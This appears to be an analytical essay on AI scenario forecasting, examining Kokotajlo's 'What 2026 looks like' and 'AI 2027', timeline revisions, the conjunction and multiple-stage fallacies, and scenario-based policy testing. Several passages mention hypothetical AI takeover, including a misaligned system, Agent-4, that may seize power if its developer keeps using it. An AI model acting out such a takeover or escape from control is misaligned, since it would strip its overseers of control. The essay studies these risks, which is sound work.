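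Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, had made a similar point on the day it came out, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team left the story unchanged because 2027 was still his modal prediction and because it "would be annoying to change". Since the other members had later medians, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

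This history weakens one part of Harms's argument. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. So the date came from a separate forecast, not simply from adding up optimistic steps. It turned from a median into a mode because the forecast changed while the scenario's date didn't. This doesn't affect Harms's criticism of the scenario's smoothness, which Lifland more or less conceded.

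The difference between mode and median also matters when forecasters change their minds. Early in 2026, several newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its predictions, but they compared the old modal year, 2027, with new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so a reader who took 2027 as the starting point would have overestimated the change by about a year.

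### The unfinished story of 2027

The 2021 story is a small test of whether Kokotajlo's method gives earlier dates than his medians. He published only the years up to 2026, but in a later comment on *What 2026 looks like* he described how the story would have continued. AI takes over in his draft of 2027, and the "singularity", when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, follows between 2027 and 2029. He stopped there because he found a takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he never finished the story.

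His median for AGI at the time was around 2029, about two years after AI takes over in the story. The gap is in the direction that the five-step example predicts, but it is smaller. The takeover comes roughly six years after the time of writing and his median roughly eight, while the corresponding figures in the example are five and 8.2 years.

This is only one example, and its two dates refer to different events, an AI takeover and AGI. The takeover might come after AGI, which would make the true gap larger than two years. It might also come first, if an AI that is worse than experts at many tasks is good enough at persuasion or hacking. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030. That event is closer to what happens in the draft, and using it would make the gap about three years. The 2029 date is also approximate, since he gave it as "something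 like 2029" more than a year after he wrote the story.

He doesn't seem to have changed his median straight away because of the draft. According to AI Futures Project, his median was still 2029 in early 2022 and fell to 2027 only in December of that year. Someone who believed that 2027 was the single most likely year for a takeover could consistently keep a median of 2029 if he also thought long delays were possible. But he could not also call a story with a takeover in 2027 his median future, at least with respect to the date, so the title fits the five years he published better than the unpublished draft for 2027.

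### When the story is too slow

A chain of most likely steps can also be too slow, although Harms's argument suggests that it will always be too fast. The writer in the five-step example asked how long the next step would take and answered one year. Suppose he instead asks, for each year, whether the next step happens in it. In the first year the chance is 27%, so he writes that it doesn't. In the second year, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance is 60%, so he writes that it does. At two years for each step, the story takes ten years, nearly two more than the median.

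Kokotajlo's instruction to write "a future history of 2023" allows either question, and he could easily have asked one about chip factories and the other about Diplomacy. The yearly question causes the most error when events are rare. No particular AI breakthrough is likely in any given year, so a writer who always chooses the likelier answer will never include one, even though some breakthrough is quite likely within five years. *AI 2027* does include breakthroughs, such as AI systems that by March 2027 reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, an advance Harms regarded as a major uncertainty.

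A story can also be too slow when there are several ways to reach the same result. Suppose five teams try different approaches to one problem, each with the same lognormal duration as before, and only one has to succeed. The median time until the first success is about 0.73 years. A writer who follows one team and gives it the most likely duration will put the success at one year, which is too late. Something like this may have happened with Diplomacy. Kokotajlo expected AI to reach expert level at the game in 2025, by a method that would also produce general assistants. He later said this happened sooner than he expected, and in a way that was less useful for other tasks.

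Finally, the trends themselves can speed up, as his team's 2026 forecasts show. The team focused mainly on the *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's medians earlier, and in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again.

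| Median date for an automated coder | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

In April, much of the change came from the *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements. Kokotajlo had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and he revised this to every 4. He also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by roughly six months at the new rate.

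The August forecast illustrates how a steady trend can be too slow. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as productive, that the gain above normal productivity was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. At that steady rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 times normal productivity in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. In the team's full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI does more of the coding, and his estimates give a date around the end of 2027. His 2021 story has no comparable acceleration, since AI helps to design chips in 2024 but the effect is small.

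These revisions have brought the forecasts closer to the scenario, but a gap remains. By August, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, so Harms, who said the scenario would look too fast, has been right so far. But at 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months after AI in the scenario comes close to automating all coding. On these estimates, moving every date back three or four years in response to his criticism would have been an overcorrection.

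The August forecasts also give some chance of long delays, which puts the median later than the mode. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. These dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months after the forecast, each roughly three times as far away as the one before, which is the pattern of a lognormal distribution. A lognormal with those figures would have its mode around the spring of 2027, some eight months before the median. Lifland allowed for much longer delays, giving a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance only by October 2070. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, one reason for such a distribution is that computing power and the number of researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so if AI hasn't arrived by then, each further advance will take longer.

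Even these medians leave out some of the surprises that Harms had in mind. The team had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that they did not. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 therefore assumes that no government slows AI down, and allowing for that possibility would make the median later.

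## What a detailed story shows that a probability does not

Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, November 2027, is a better guide to timing than a story built from likely steps, but he sees other reasons to write one. He told Collier that writing a future out in full can change the writer's mind about how plausible it is, and that a concrete story helps people who disagree understand each other's positions.

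### Changing the writer's own estimate

Kokotajlo told Collier that people may dismiss a possibility as crazy, then work through it and find that every step makes sense. They may also expect a possibility but discover, when they try to write it down, that it isn't coherent and "you can't fix the plot holes."

Writing the story can change a forecast even though the writer learns nothing new about the world, because people rarely work out everything that follows from what they already know. The homeowner knows that her fitter needs four weeks to get the cabinets in, that the mason can't measure for the stone worktop until they are in place, and that the stone takes two weeks to cut. She had still given a 45% chance to finishing by week five. When she writes out the schedule week by week, she sees that she can't finish before week six. If she rules out weeks four and five and scales up her other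 chances in proportion, her median moves from week six to week seven.

Working through the steps can also make an outcome seem more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses the objection that clever AI can't speed up research much without more computing power. Scott Alexander thinks the objection has some merit, but he points to small gains that are still possible, such as running the same AI researchers faster. The AI 2027 team also asked human AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. These gains build on one another, and when the team worked through the consequences, it got a takeoff of about a year.

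If five separate gains each made research 20% faster, research would go about 2.5 times as fast (1.2^5), even before the improved AI found further gains. Someone who considers the five gains one at a time could easily dismiss them all and be surprised by the combined effect. Still, a spreadsheet could do this calculation as well as a story could, and the result depends on researchers' guesses about helpers they had never had.

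A writer's failure to find a plausible story for an outcome is some evidence against that outcome, but weaker evidence than it looks, because the writer may lack imagination. One participant in a LessWrong discussion doubted that power could pass very quickly from people to AI systems without a forcible takeover, partly because no story of a quick and peaceful transfer seemed to make sense. Shlegeris had been unable to write a plausible trajectory for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff, but that hardly proves that takeoff will be fast.

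Writers also miss flaws in the parts of a story they don't check. Kokotajlo imagined that the AI assistants of 2026 would play video games with their owners, since developers already knew how to train AI on games. He told Collier that he hadn't thought about how expensive it would be for a model to process so much video, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring, and that he should have done more "napkin math".

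### Finding questions nobody had asked

Kokotajlo's best example of what he gained from the method is a passage on "chatbot class consciousness", a phrase he adapted from Marx. It is about how chatbots come to describe themselves, and what they and their users come to believe chatbots are like and want. He told Collier that he thought of the question only when he reached that point in writing the story.

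Kokotajlo had already put hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users into the story, so he had to decide what they would talk about. Some would ask the chatbot whether it had feelings, or what it thought about politics. The chatbot would have to give some answer, and its maker would care what the answer was. In the story, chatbots learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way their training rewards. Their early answers are random and embarrassing, so the companies train them to avoid such answers. Kokotajlo predicted that the companies would start with flat denials that neural networks have feelings or desires, and that customers would push them towards more interesting answers.

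He now considers this partly right and thinks he gave market forces too much weight. He also missed a feedback loop in which people post their strangest chatbot conversations online, the posts become training data, and later models pick up the same ideas. But even a wrong answer would have been somewhat useful in 2021, when few people were asking the question.

A forecaster can't give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* lists the creation of important questions as one of three bottlenecks for crowd forecasting, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions. It also notes that there are few success stories of crowd forecasts changing an important decision. Someone listing questions about AI in 2021 would naturally have started with the quantities people were already arguing over, such as model sizes, training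 costs and the date of human-level AI. They would have been more likely to think of the question about chatbots' feelings if they pictured a bored, ordinary person talking to a chatbot.

However, a story raises only questions about the events it describes. If Kokotajlo had decided that chatbots were a fad that ended in 2023, he would never have reached this one, though he might have found others that he missed. We also have only his word that he would not have thought of this question some other way, but his claim is plausible.

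### Giving people something specific to dispute

People who argue about AI often use abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff", or a "unipolar" world versus a "multipolar" one with several powerful AI projects. Kokotajlo thinks this causes some unnecessary confusion, which would clear up if each side told a story describing how it thinks things would look.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms went through the *AI 2027* scenario one period at a time. For mid-2025 he wrote "Full agreement." He first objected to the section on late 2025, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its competitors by at least three months. Harms thought this was very wrong, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others were close together and differed in ways that mattered. He expected fiercer competition than the scenario describes, and a stronger China.

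Comparing only the dates would have missed most of this. Harms expected events to go slower than in the scenario, "but not by much". But the size of the lead matters, because a company three months ahead can spend two months checking whether its newest AI is safe and still be in front, while a company level with its rival can't. Two people with the same median could disagree completely about the size of the lead, and therefore about whether a voluntary pause has any chance.

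The exchanges of 2021 were smaller. Kokotajlo's sample criticism for the AI Impacts workshop, that the American government would surely do something at that point, applies only to a specific moment in a story. It would make no sense as a response to a median forecast of 2029. Grace's objection to his 2024 entry, about where Americans get their news, was just as specific, and the only change it led to in the text was an added note.

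He admitted to Grace that he didn't know whether most Americans would rely on social media, which was more useful than the edit. He had stated something close to a coin toss as flatly as everything else, and readers found out only because she objected. She did this in a comment, without having to write a rival history of the 2020s.

One commenter who wanted more scenarios conceded that they would not settle technical disputes, such as whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of computers. Each side can write a coherent story from its own technical premise, and the stories will differ because of a disagreement both sides already knew about.

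### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

In October 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, recommended in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that people who propose AI policies test them with detailed stories. The proposer tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and sees where it runs into difficulty. The post lists six kinds of weakness that this can expose.

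| Weakness | Example | The difficulty in a concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights (appeals to values that nobody opposes) | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | The proposer may have no idea what this would involve |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AGI can also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | China starts racing too, and nobody has planned how to use the lead |
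| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Countries that want to race look for ways to break it |
| Inconsistencies | An early pause agreed by the US and China | Neither side has the technology to check on the other |
| Missing what's important | Legal liability for AI developers | It barely affects the most dangerous decision |

The liability example is set in 2027 and assumes that events go as they do in *AI 2027*. The company OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 internally to make its research 50 times as fast, but doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned (has the aims its developers intended). A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would drastically slow OpenBrain's research and put DeepCent in the lead.

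Now suppose Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, requiring AI developers to pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. The law might have prevented some risky public releases. But OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-4, so no customer has a claim against it. If Agent-4 seizes power, there may be no court left to award damages, and an American law does nothing to slow DeepCent. OpenBrain's directors therefore face almost the same choice as they would without the law.

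AI Futures Project accepts two replies from supporters of liability. They may be worried mainly about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts survive and the threat of damages can work. Or they may see liability as one useful part of a larger package. For a modest measure like that, the post suggests writing a scenario in which liability matters, then judging how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the main story to reach it.

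Liability fails in this scenario largely because the scenario already contains a race and an AI that nobody can trust. Testing a policy against a scenario is fairest when people use the future they themselves expect. AI Futures Project criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but propose liability anyway.

The group's own experience is better evidence that the test can change a plan. While drafting its next scenario, which became *AI 2040*, the group wanted the story to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme to the earlier part of the story to develop the technology. The group says this also changed its current policy priorities.

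A policy can pass the test and still be a bad one. The post compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates in a building firm's bid, which a client should insist on seeing but which don't entitle the firm to the contract. One of the post's tools is to check that everyone in the story is already acting in their own best interests. A reader objected that leaders act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The post allows for people who fail to follow their interests if the writer gives an explicit reason. But whims are hard to write into a plausible story, since a reader can call any particular one arbitrary.

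### What a probability does better

A *resolvable question* is worded so that its answer can later be settled as true, false or a number. "Will more than half of American adults name social media as their main source of news in a given 2024 survey?" is resolvable because anyone can score the forecasts once the survey comes out.

A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. She can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating, because if she believes the chance is *p* and states *q*, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

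There is no similar way to score a story. A judge can count the statements that came true, but the total depends on how she divides the text into statements, and Kokotajlo's 50/50 guess about the news counts as much as a claim he was sure of.

Probabilities from different people are also easy to combine. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 20%, 30% and 70%. The average is 40%. If the event happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.41, while the averaged forecast scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.21 and 0.16. Either way, the averaged forecast beats the forecasters' average score by about 0.05, which is the variance of the three probabilities, so averaging helps most when people disagree. But nobody can average a story in which China blockades Taiwan with one in which it doesn't, so an editor merging them would have to choose whether the blockade happens.

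The clearest advantage of a probability over a story is that it shows how unsure the forecaster is. AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about, and that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Readers also can't easily tell which details the rest of the story depends on, so they can get stuck arguing about trivial ones. *AI 2027* came with footnotes, expandable boxes and supplementary reports to deal with both problems. Without them, a reader couldn't know that Lifland gave the goal at the centre of the plot a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

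Kokotajlo doesn't dispute any of this. He told Collier that traditional forecasting is great, that he encourages everybody to do it, and that stories are "a complement to it rather than a substitute". Writing the story led him to wonder what chatbots would say about their feelings, and a forecaster could turn that into a resolvable question: at the end of 2026, will the most popular chatbot flatly deny having feelings when a user asks? She could then estimate the probability, which the story could not provide. Others have since built methods that combine the two, including RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*.

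### One path through a cloud of possibilities

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argued that AI able to replace human labour would entrench those who already hold power. In the comments, Matthew Barnett called this picture too static, because AI systems would become full participants in society, with goals of their own. Another commenter, who expected society to react quite differently, asked Barnett for a detailed scenario.

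Barnett was not entirely opposed to the exercise, but he said it reflected a view of the future that he tried to avoid. He saw the future as "a cloud of uncertainty", a wide range of possibilities that gets harder to map the further ahead he looks. He thought a detailed scenario would therefore become less meaningful in its later years, and even misleading, because readers would think he was confident in one particular model of events.

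Kokotajlo answered that they didn't really disagree about this. He also saw a wide array of uncertain possibilities that were harder to map at longer range, and he still loved scenario forecasting. The commenter who had made the request added that people often think better about a specific story, so writing one can still be worthwhile, and that Barnett's story would be the easiest way to find out where the two of them differed. These replies address Barnett's point about the uncertainty of the future, but they do much less to address his worry that readers will mistake a scenario for a confident prediction.

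A later LessWrong commenter on *AI 2027* described each person's expectations as a broad distribution over possible futures, with many unknown factors behind it. The commenter argued that the best way to begin explaining such a distribution to outsiders is to draw one sample from it and write that up, because most people want to hear a concrete story from beginning to end. On this view, the details are there mainly to make the story concrete, and it matters little whether they are correct.

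This is a good defence of stories in general, but it doesn't quite describe Kokotajlo's method, because he chose the most plausible continuation each time instead of drawing one at random. In the earlier example of ten possible shocks, a random sample would include 1.5 of them on average, while a writer who always picks the most likely continuation would include none. A reader who mistook that story for a typical sample would conclude that the forecaster expects a quiet few years.

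A single story, even one drawn at random from the possible futures, can't show how widely those futures vary. Readers need several stories for that. With random draws, it takes at least five stories before a shock with a 15% chance is more likely than not to appear in at least one of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which is about the risk that AI causes a catastrophe for all humanity, recommends judging strategies against several plausible futures, as a complement to forecasting. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) takes this approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It combined six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures, and left out any new action by the British government so that officials could try their own policies in each. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of all five. Because it chose them for contrast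 and did not draw them at random, officials still need some other way to judge how likely each one is.

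## The objection that a detailed story is almost certainly false

The real future will almost certainly not match any of GO-Science's five scenarios in every detail, and anyone could have predicted the same of Kokotajlo's story the day he posted it. Some critics think this is enough to dismiss such stories. Kokotajlo accepts the premise but thinks the stories are valuable anyway. He told Collier that a fully worked-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and that its writer is bound to get a lot wrong.

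### The product rule

The chance that two claims are both true is their *joint probability*. The product rule says how to find it:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For a longer list of claims, a forecaster multiplies the chances of each claim given that all the earlier ones are true. If the claims are independent, the truth of one doesn't change the chance of another, so she can multiply their separate chances.

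Suppose a story makes forty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all forty are true is 0.8^40, or about one in 7,500. But the expected number of true claims is 40 × 0.8 = 32, and the actual number will usually be between 27 and 37.

| Chance of each claim | Expected number true, out of 40 | Chance that all 40 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | About 1 in 750 million |
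| 80% | 32 | About 1 in 7,500 |
| 95% | 38 | About 1 in 8 |
| 99% | 39.6 | About 2 in 3 |

Anyone who says that the whole story will happen cannot answer this objection unless they are almost certain of every claim. But the objection applies about equally to good and bad stories. The stories in the first two rows are both almost certainly false, yet any reader would prefer the second. Someone who tossed a coin for each claim would expect to get only 20 right. Readers also rarely need every claim to be true. If a reader's plan depends on three of the 80% claims, the chance that all three hold is 51%, which is a weak basis for a plan but far higher than the 0.013% chance that the whole story is true.

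A story can't be more likely than its least likely claim, even when the claims aren't independent. Lifland gives the AI systems' goal in *AI 2027* a probability of 10% or 20%, so he can't consistently give the complete scenario a higher one.

### Why extra detail can seem to make a story likelier

A story can't be more probable than any one of its parts. This is called the *conjunction rule*, and people often break it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a fictional woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most participants thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more probable than the second. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

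The most important experiment for forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

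The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (A few very high answers distort a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.) The longer claim cannot be more probable than the shorter one, but the forecasters who saw the longer claim rated it more than three times as likely.

The gap was smaller in two similar comparisons. Students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The Istanbul forecasters estimated a 0.22% chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

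Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. The first group may not have thought of Poland. In that case the first group's 0.14% was the mistaken figure, and the extra detail helped the second group by reminding them of a way that relations could break down. Kokotajlo hopes that writing a story will help its writer in much the same way, so the experiment is weaker evidence against his method than it first appears.

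An oversight can't explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results, though. They asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students saw both statements together, so neither could remind them of something missing from the other, but 58% still chose the longer one. When the age described a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error.

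Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. Readers of a year-by-year story are especially prone to this mistake, because each year supplies causes for the next. They may agree that the assistants of 2026 are likely given the Diplomacy breakthrough of 2025, and then conclude that both are likely to happen.

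The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that much of the effect comes from how experimenters ask the question. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts his view that biases like this one can disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Changing the format doesn't always work. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for the percentage of men in the survey who fitted each description, 65% of 147 students still gave the narrower group the higher figure. A forecaster may still benefit from imagining 100 possible futures and asking how many contain the breakthrough, then how many of those also contain the assistants, because this makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger.

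Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set limits on its probability. But they thought scenarios could be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating that probability.

### "Burdensome Details"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Max Harms works, applied these experiments to predictions about the future in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He warned that the conjunction fallacy would let futurists produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" and lead readers to accept many unsupported claims along with a few strong ones.

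The Istanbul forecasters couldn't compare the two versions, so Yudkowsky asked what habit would have prevented their mistake. He answered that they should have been alarmed by the word "and" and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. The two averages differ by a factor of 3.4, so this cut would have brought the estimate for the longer claim just below the estimate for the shorter one. His figure assumes that the estimate from the group that had not read about Poland was right.

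He also suggested measuring how absurd a claim is in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A policy with a one in two chance counts as one bit and one with a one in sixteen chance as four, so together they count as five bits, or one chance in 32. Because the bits add up, a plausible detail can never make up for an implausible one. Adding also makes small doubts visible. An 80% claim adds only about a third of a bit, but forty of them add nearly 13.

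Yudkowsky's main advice is to ask of each detail in a story, "How do we know this detail?" His example is a forecast in which China refuses to obey an agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. Evidence that arms races happen is not evidence that China will start this one. Similarly, evidence that language models keep improving supports Kokotajlo's prediction of useful AI assistants, but not his prediction of a million gamers playing Diplomacy against AI.

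The objection is right about how to assign probabilities, but a writer who followed it would leave out much of what Kokotajlo wanted. He had complained that Christiano's stories had no dates or numbers, and each date he added to his own story made it less likely to be true and easier to criticise. Yudkowsky's question is also very close to the criticism Kokotajlo wanted from reviewers at the vignettes workshop, who could not ask how the writer knew a detail unless the story included it.

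### Comparing stories of equal detail

Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, so the divergence alone can't refute him. In *What 2026 looks like*, he wanted critics to compare his story with an equally detailed one from 2021 that "sticks its neck out just as much".

Statisticians compare hypotheses in much the same way. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to what happened. If someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has the same chance, about one in a million. The low probability of the sequence that comes up is therefore not evidence that the coin is unfair. The sequence would be evidence of that only if another hypothesis, such as a coin weighted towards heads, gave it a higher probability.

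Suppose two writers in 2021 answer the same forty yes-or-no questions about the next five years, each with 80% confidence in every answer. The first gets 30 right and the second gets 24. If the questions are independent, the likelihood of these results is 0.8^30 × 0.2^10 for the first writer and 0.8^24 × 0.2^16 for the second. The first likelihood is 4^6, or 4,096, times the second. Both stories are false as a whole, but the results strongly favour the first writer's judgement.

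The two stories need to be equally detailed because a vaguer one makes fewer claims, which gives it an unfair advantage. Five independent claims that are each 60% likely have about an 8% chance of all being true. That is nearly 600 times the chance for forty independent claims that are each 80% likely, although each of the five is less likely on its own.

In practice it is hard to tell when two stories are equally detailed. Writers answer different questions, and a critic could fill a story with forty safe predictions, such as France and Germany staying at peace. A fair comparison would match the difficulty of the claims as well as their number. The challenge also doesn't apply to a critic who disputes a single claim, as Grace did with the one about where Americans get their news.

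### Claims that share a cause

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's promises, made a much harsher version of the objection in 2025, after *AI 2027* came out. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he supposed that the scenario's darker ending required eight conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered very generous. He assumed "for simplicity" that the conditions were independent, which makes the chance of all eight 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

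That number is so tiny mainly because the calculation treats the eight conditions as independent. If they always occurred together or not at all, the answer would be 5%, more than a billion times higher. The true probability is somewhere in between. The conditions he had in mind included making AI reliable, inventing new ways for it to reason, and particular political choices. Reliable AI would speed up research and make the new ways of reasoning more likely, but it would have much less effect on what a president decides.

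Claims in a forecast often depend on the same trend. Suppose a trend, such as the falling cost of training AI, has a 70% chance of continuing. Ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and are otherwise independent. Each claim is therefore true with a chance of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. If the claims didn't share a trend, the chance that all ten are true would be 0.72^10, or about 4%. Because they do, it is 0.7 × 0.9^10 + 0.3 × 0.3^10, or about 24%.

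| | Ten independent claims | Ten claims that share a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each claim | 72% | 72% |
| Expected number true | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Chance that all ten are true | 4% | 24% |
| Chance that five or fewer are true | 12% | 29% |

The shared trend makes it six times as likely that every claim will come true, but it also more than doubles the chance that at least half will fail. If the trend continues, about nine claims should come true, and if it stops, about three. A story built on a few trends therefore tends to be mostly right or mostly wrong.

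This reply to the objection is sound but limited. With forty claims instead of ten, the chance that all are true is still only about 1%, compared with one in 500,000 if they were independent. Many details in Kokotajlo's story also don't share a cause with anything else. For example, future training costs have no bearing on whether the Mormons build their own payment system.

Shared causes also weaken the case for a writer who does well. In the comparison of two writers, the first got six more answers right, but if all six depended on one trend, she may have made only one good judgement. The evidence would then favour her by a factor closer to 4 than to 4,096.

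Marcus made a separate mistake when he multiplied the chances of eight steps along one route and concluded that there was practically no chance of reaching the ending, in which human-like creatures have replaced people. That ending is very specific, so it may well be extremely unlikely. But his calculation doesn't include the chance that AI takes over by some other route.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

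Yudkowsky had told futurists to fear the word "and", but he later objected to people who multiplied probabilities too readily. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's argument, in August 2015, that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to become the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

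Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He originally called this mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and attributed it to three errors.

The most important mistake is failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose Silver had thought there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weaker one, with a 45% chance of passing each. Trump's chance of passing the first stage would be about 50%. But once he had passed four, he would probably be exceptional (64%), and his chance of passing the last two would be 59%, not the 25% you get by multiplying 50% by 50%. At the start, his chance of passing all six would be 6%, about four times what you get by multiplying six 50% chances.

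People also treat optional steps as necessary. Arbital points out that Trump never had to win a fight at the party convention, because he won enough delegates in the fifth stage. People also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the resulting error grows with the number of steps. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* takes a claim whose correct probability is 90% and splits it into two dozen parts. Someone who cautiously gives each part 95% gets 29% for the whole. To get 90%, she would have to give each part 99.6%, which sounds overconfident.

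Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same criticism of Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their final estimate tends towards one in 2^n. This gives 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six, and Carlsmith had used both three-step and six-step versions. Soares's own estimates still differed, at 77% with three steps and 69% with six, although he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

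Carlsmith replied that some predictions really do need many things to go right, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought an "overly-specific forecast" about how a technology will develop over the next five years was a subtler example. Kokotajlo's story is such a forecast. When several steps share a cause, Carlsmith suggested stating that cause as a separate premise. For example, Silver could have asked directly how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner.

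Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics will succeed. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his estimates had been conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of no other likely route to success. He thought dividing a problem into steps was generally a good method because it makes forecasters think through what has to happen. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and he said it works much better for them than guessing the total.

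Another critic, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, objected that the name confuses dividing an event into stages with making mistakes while doing so. A second commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. This evidence is anecdotal, but Yudkowsky also offered only a couple of examples, and he admitted that a low initial estimate for Trump might not have been crazy.

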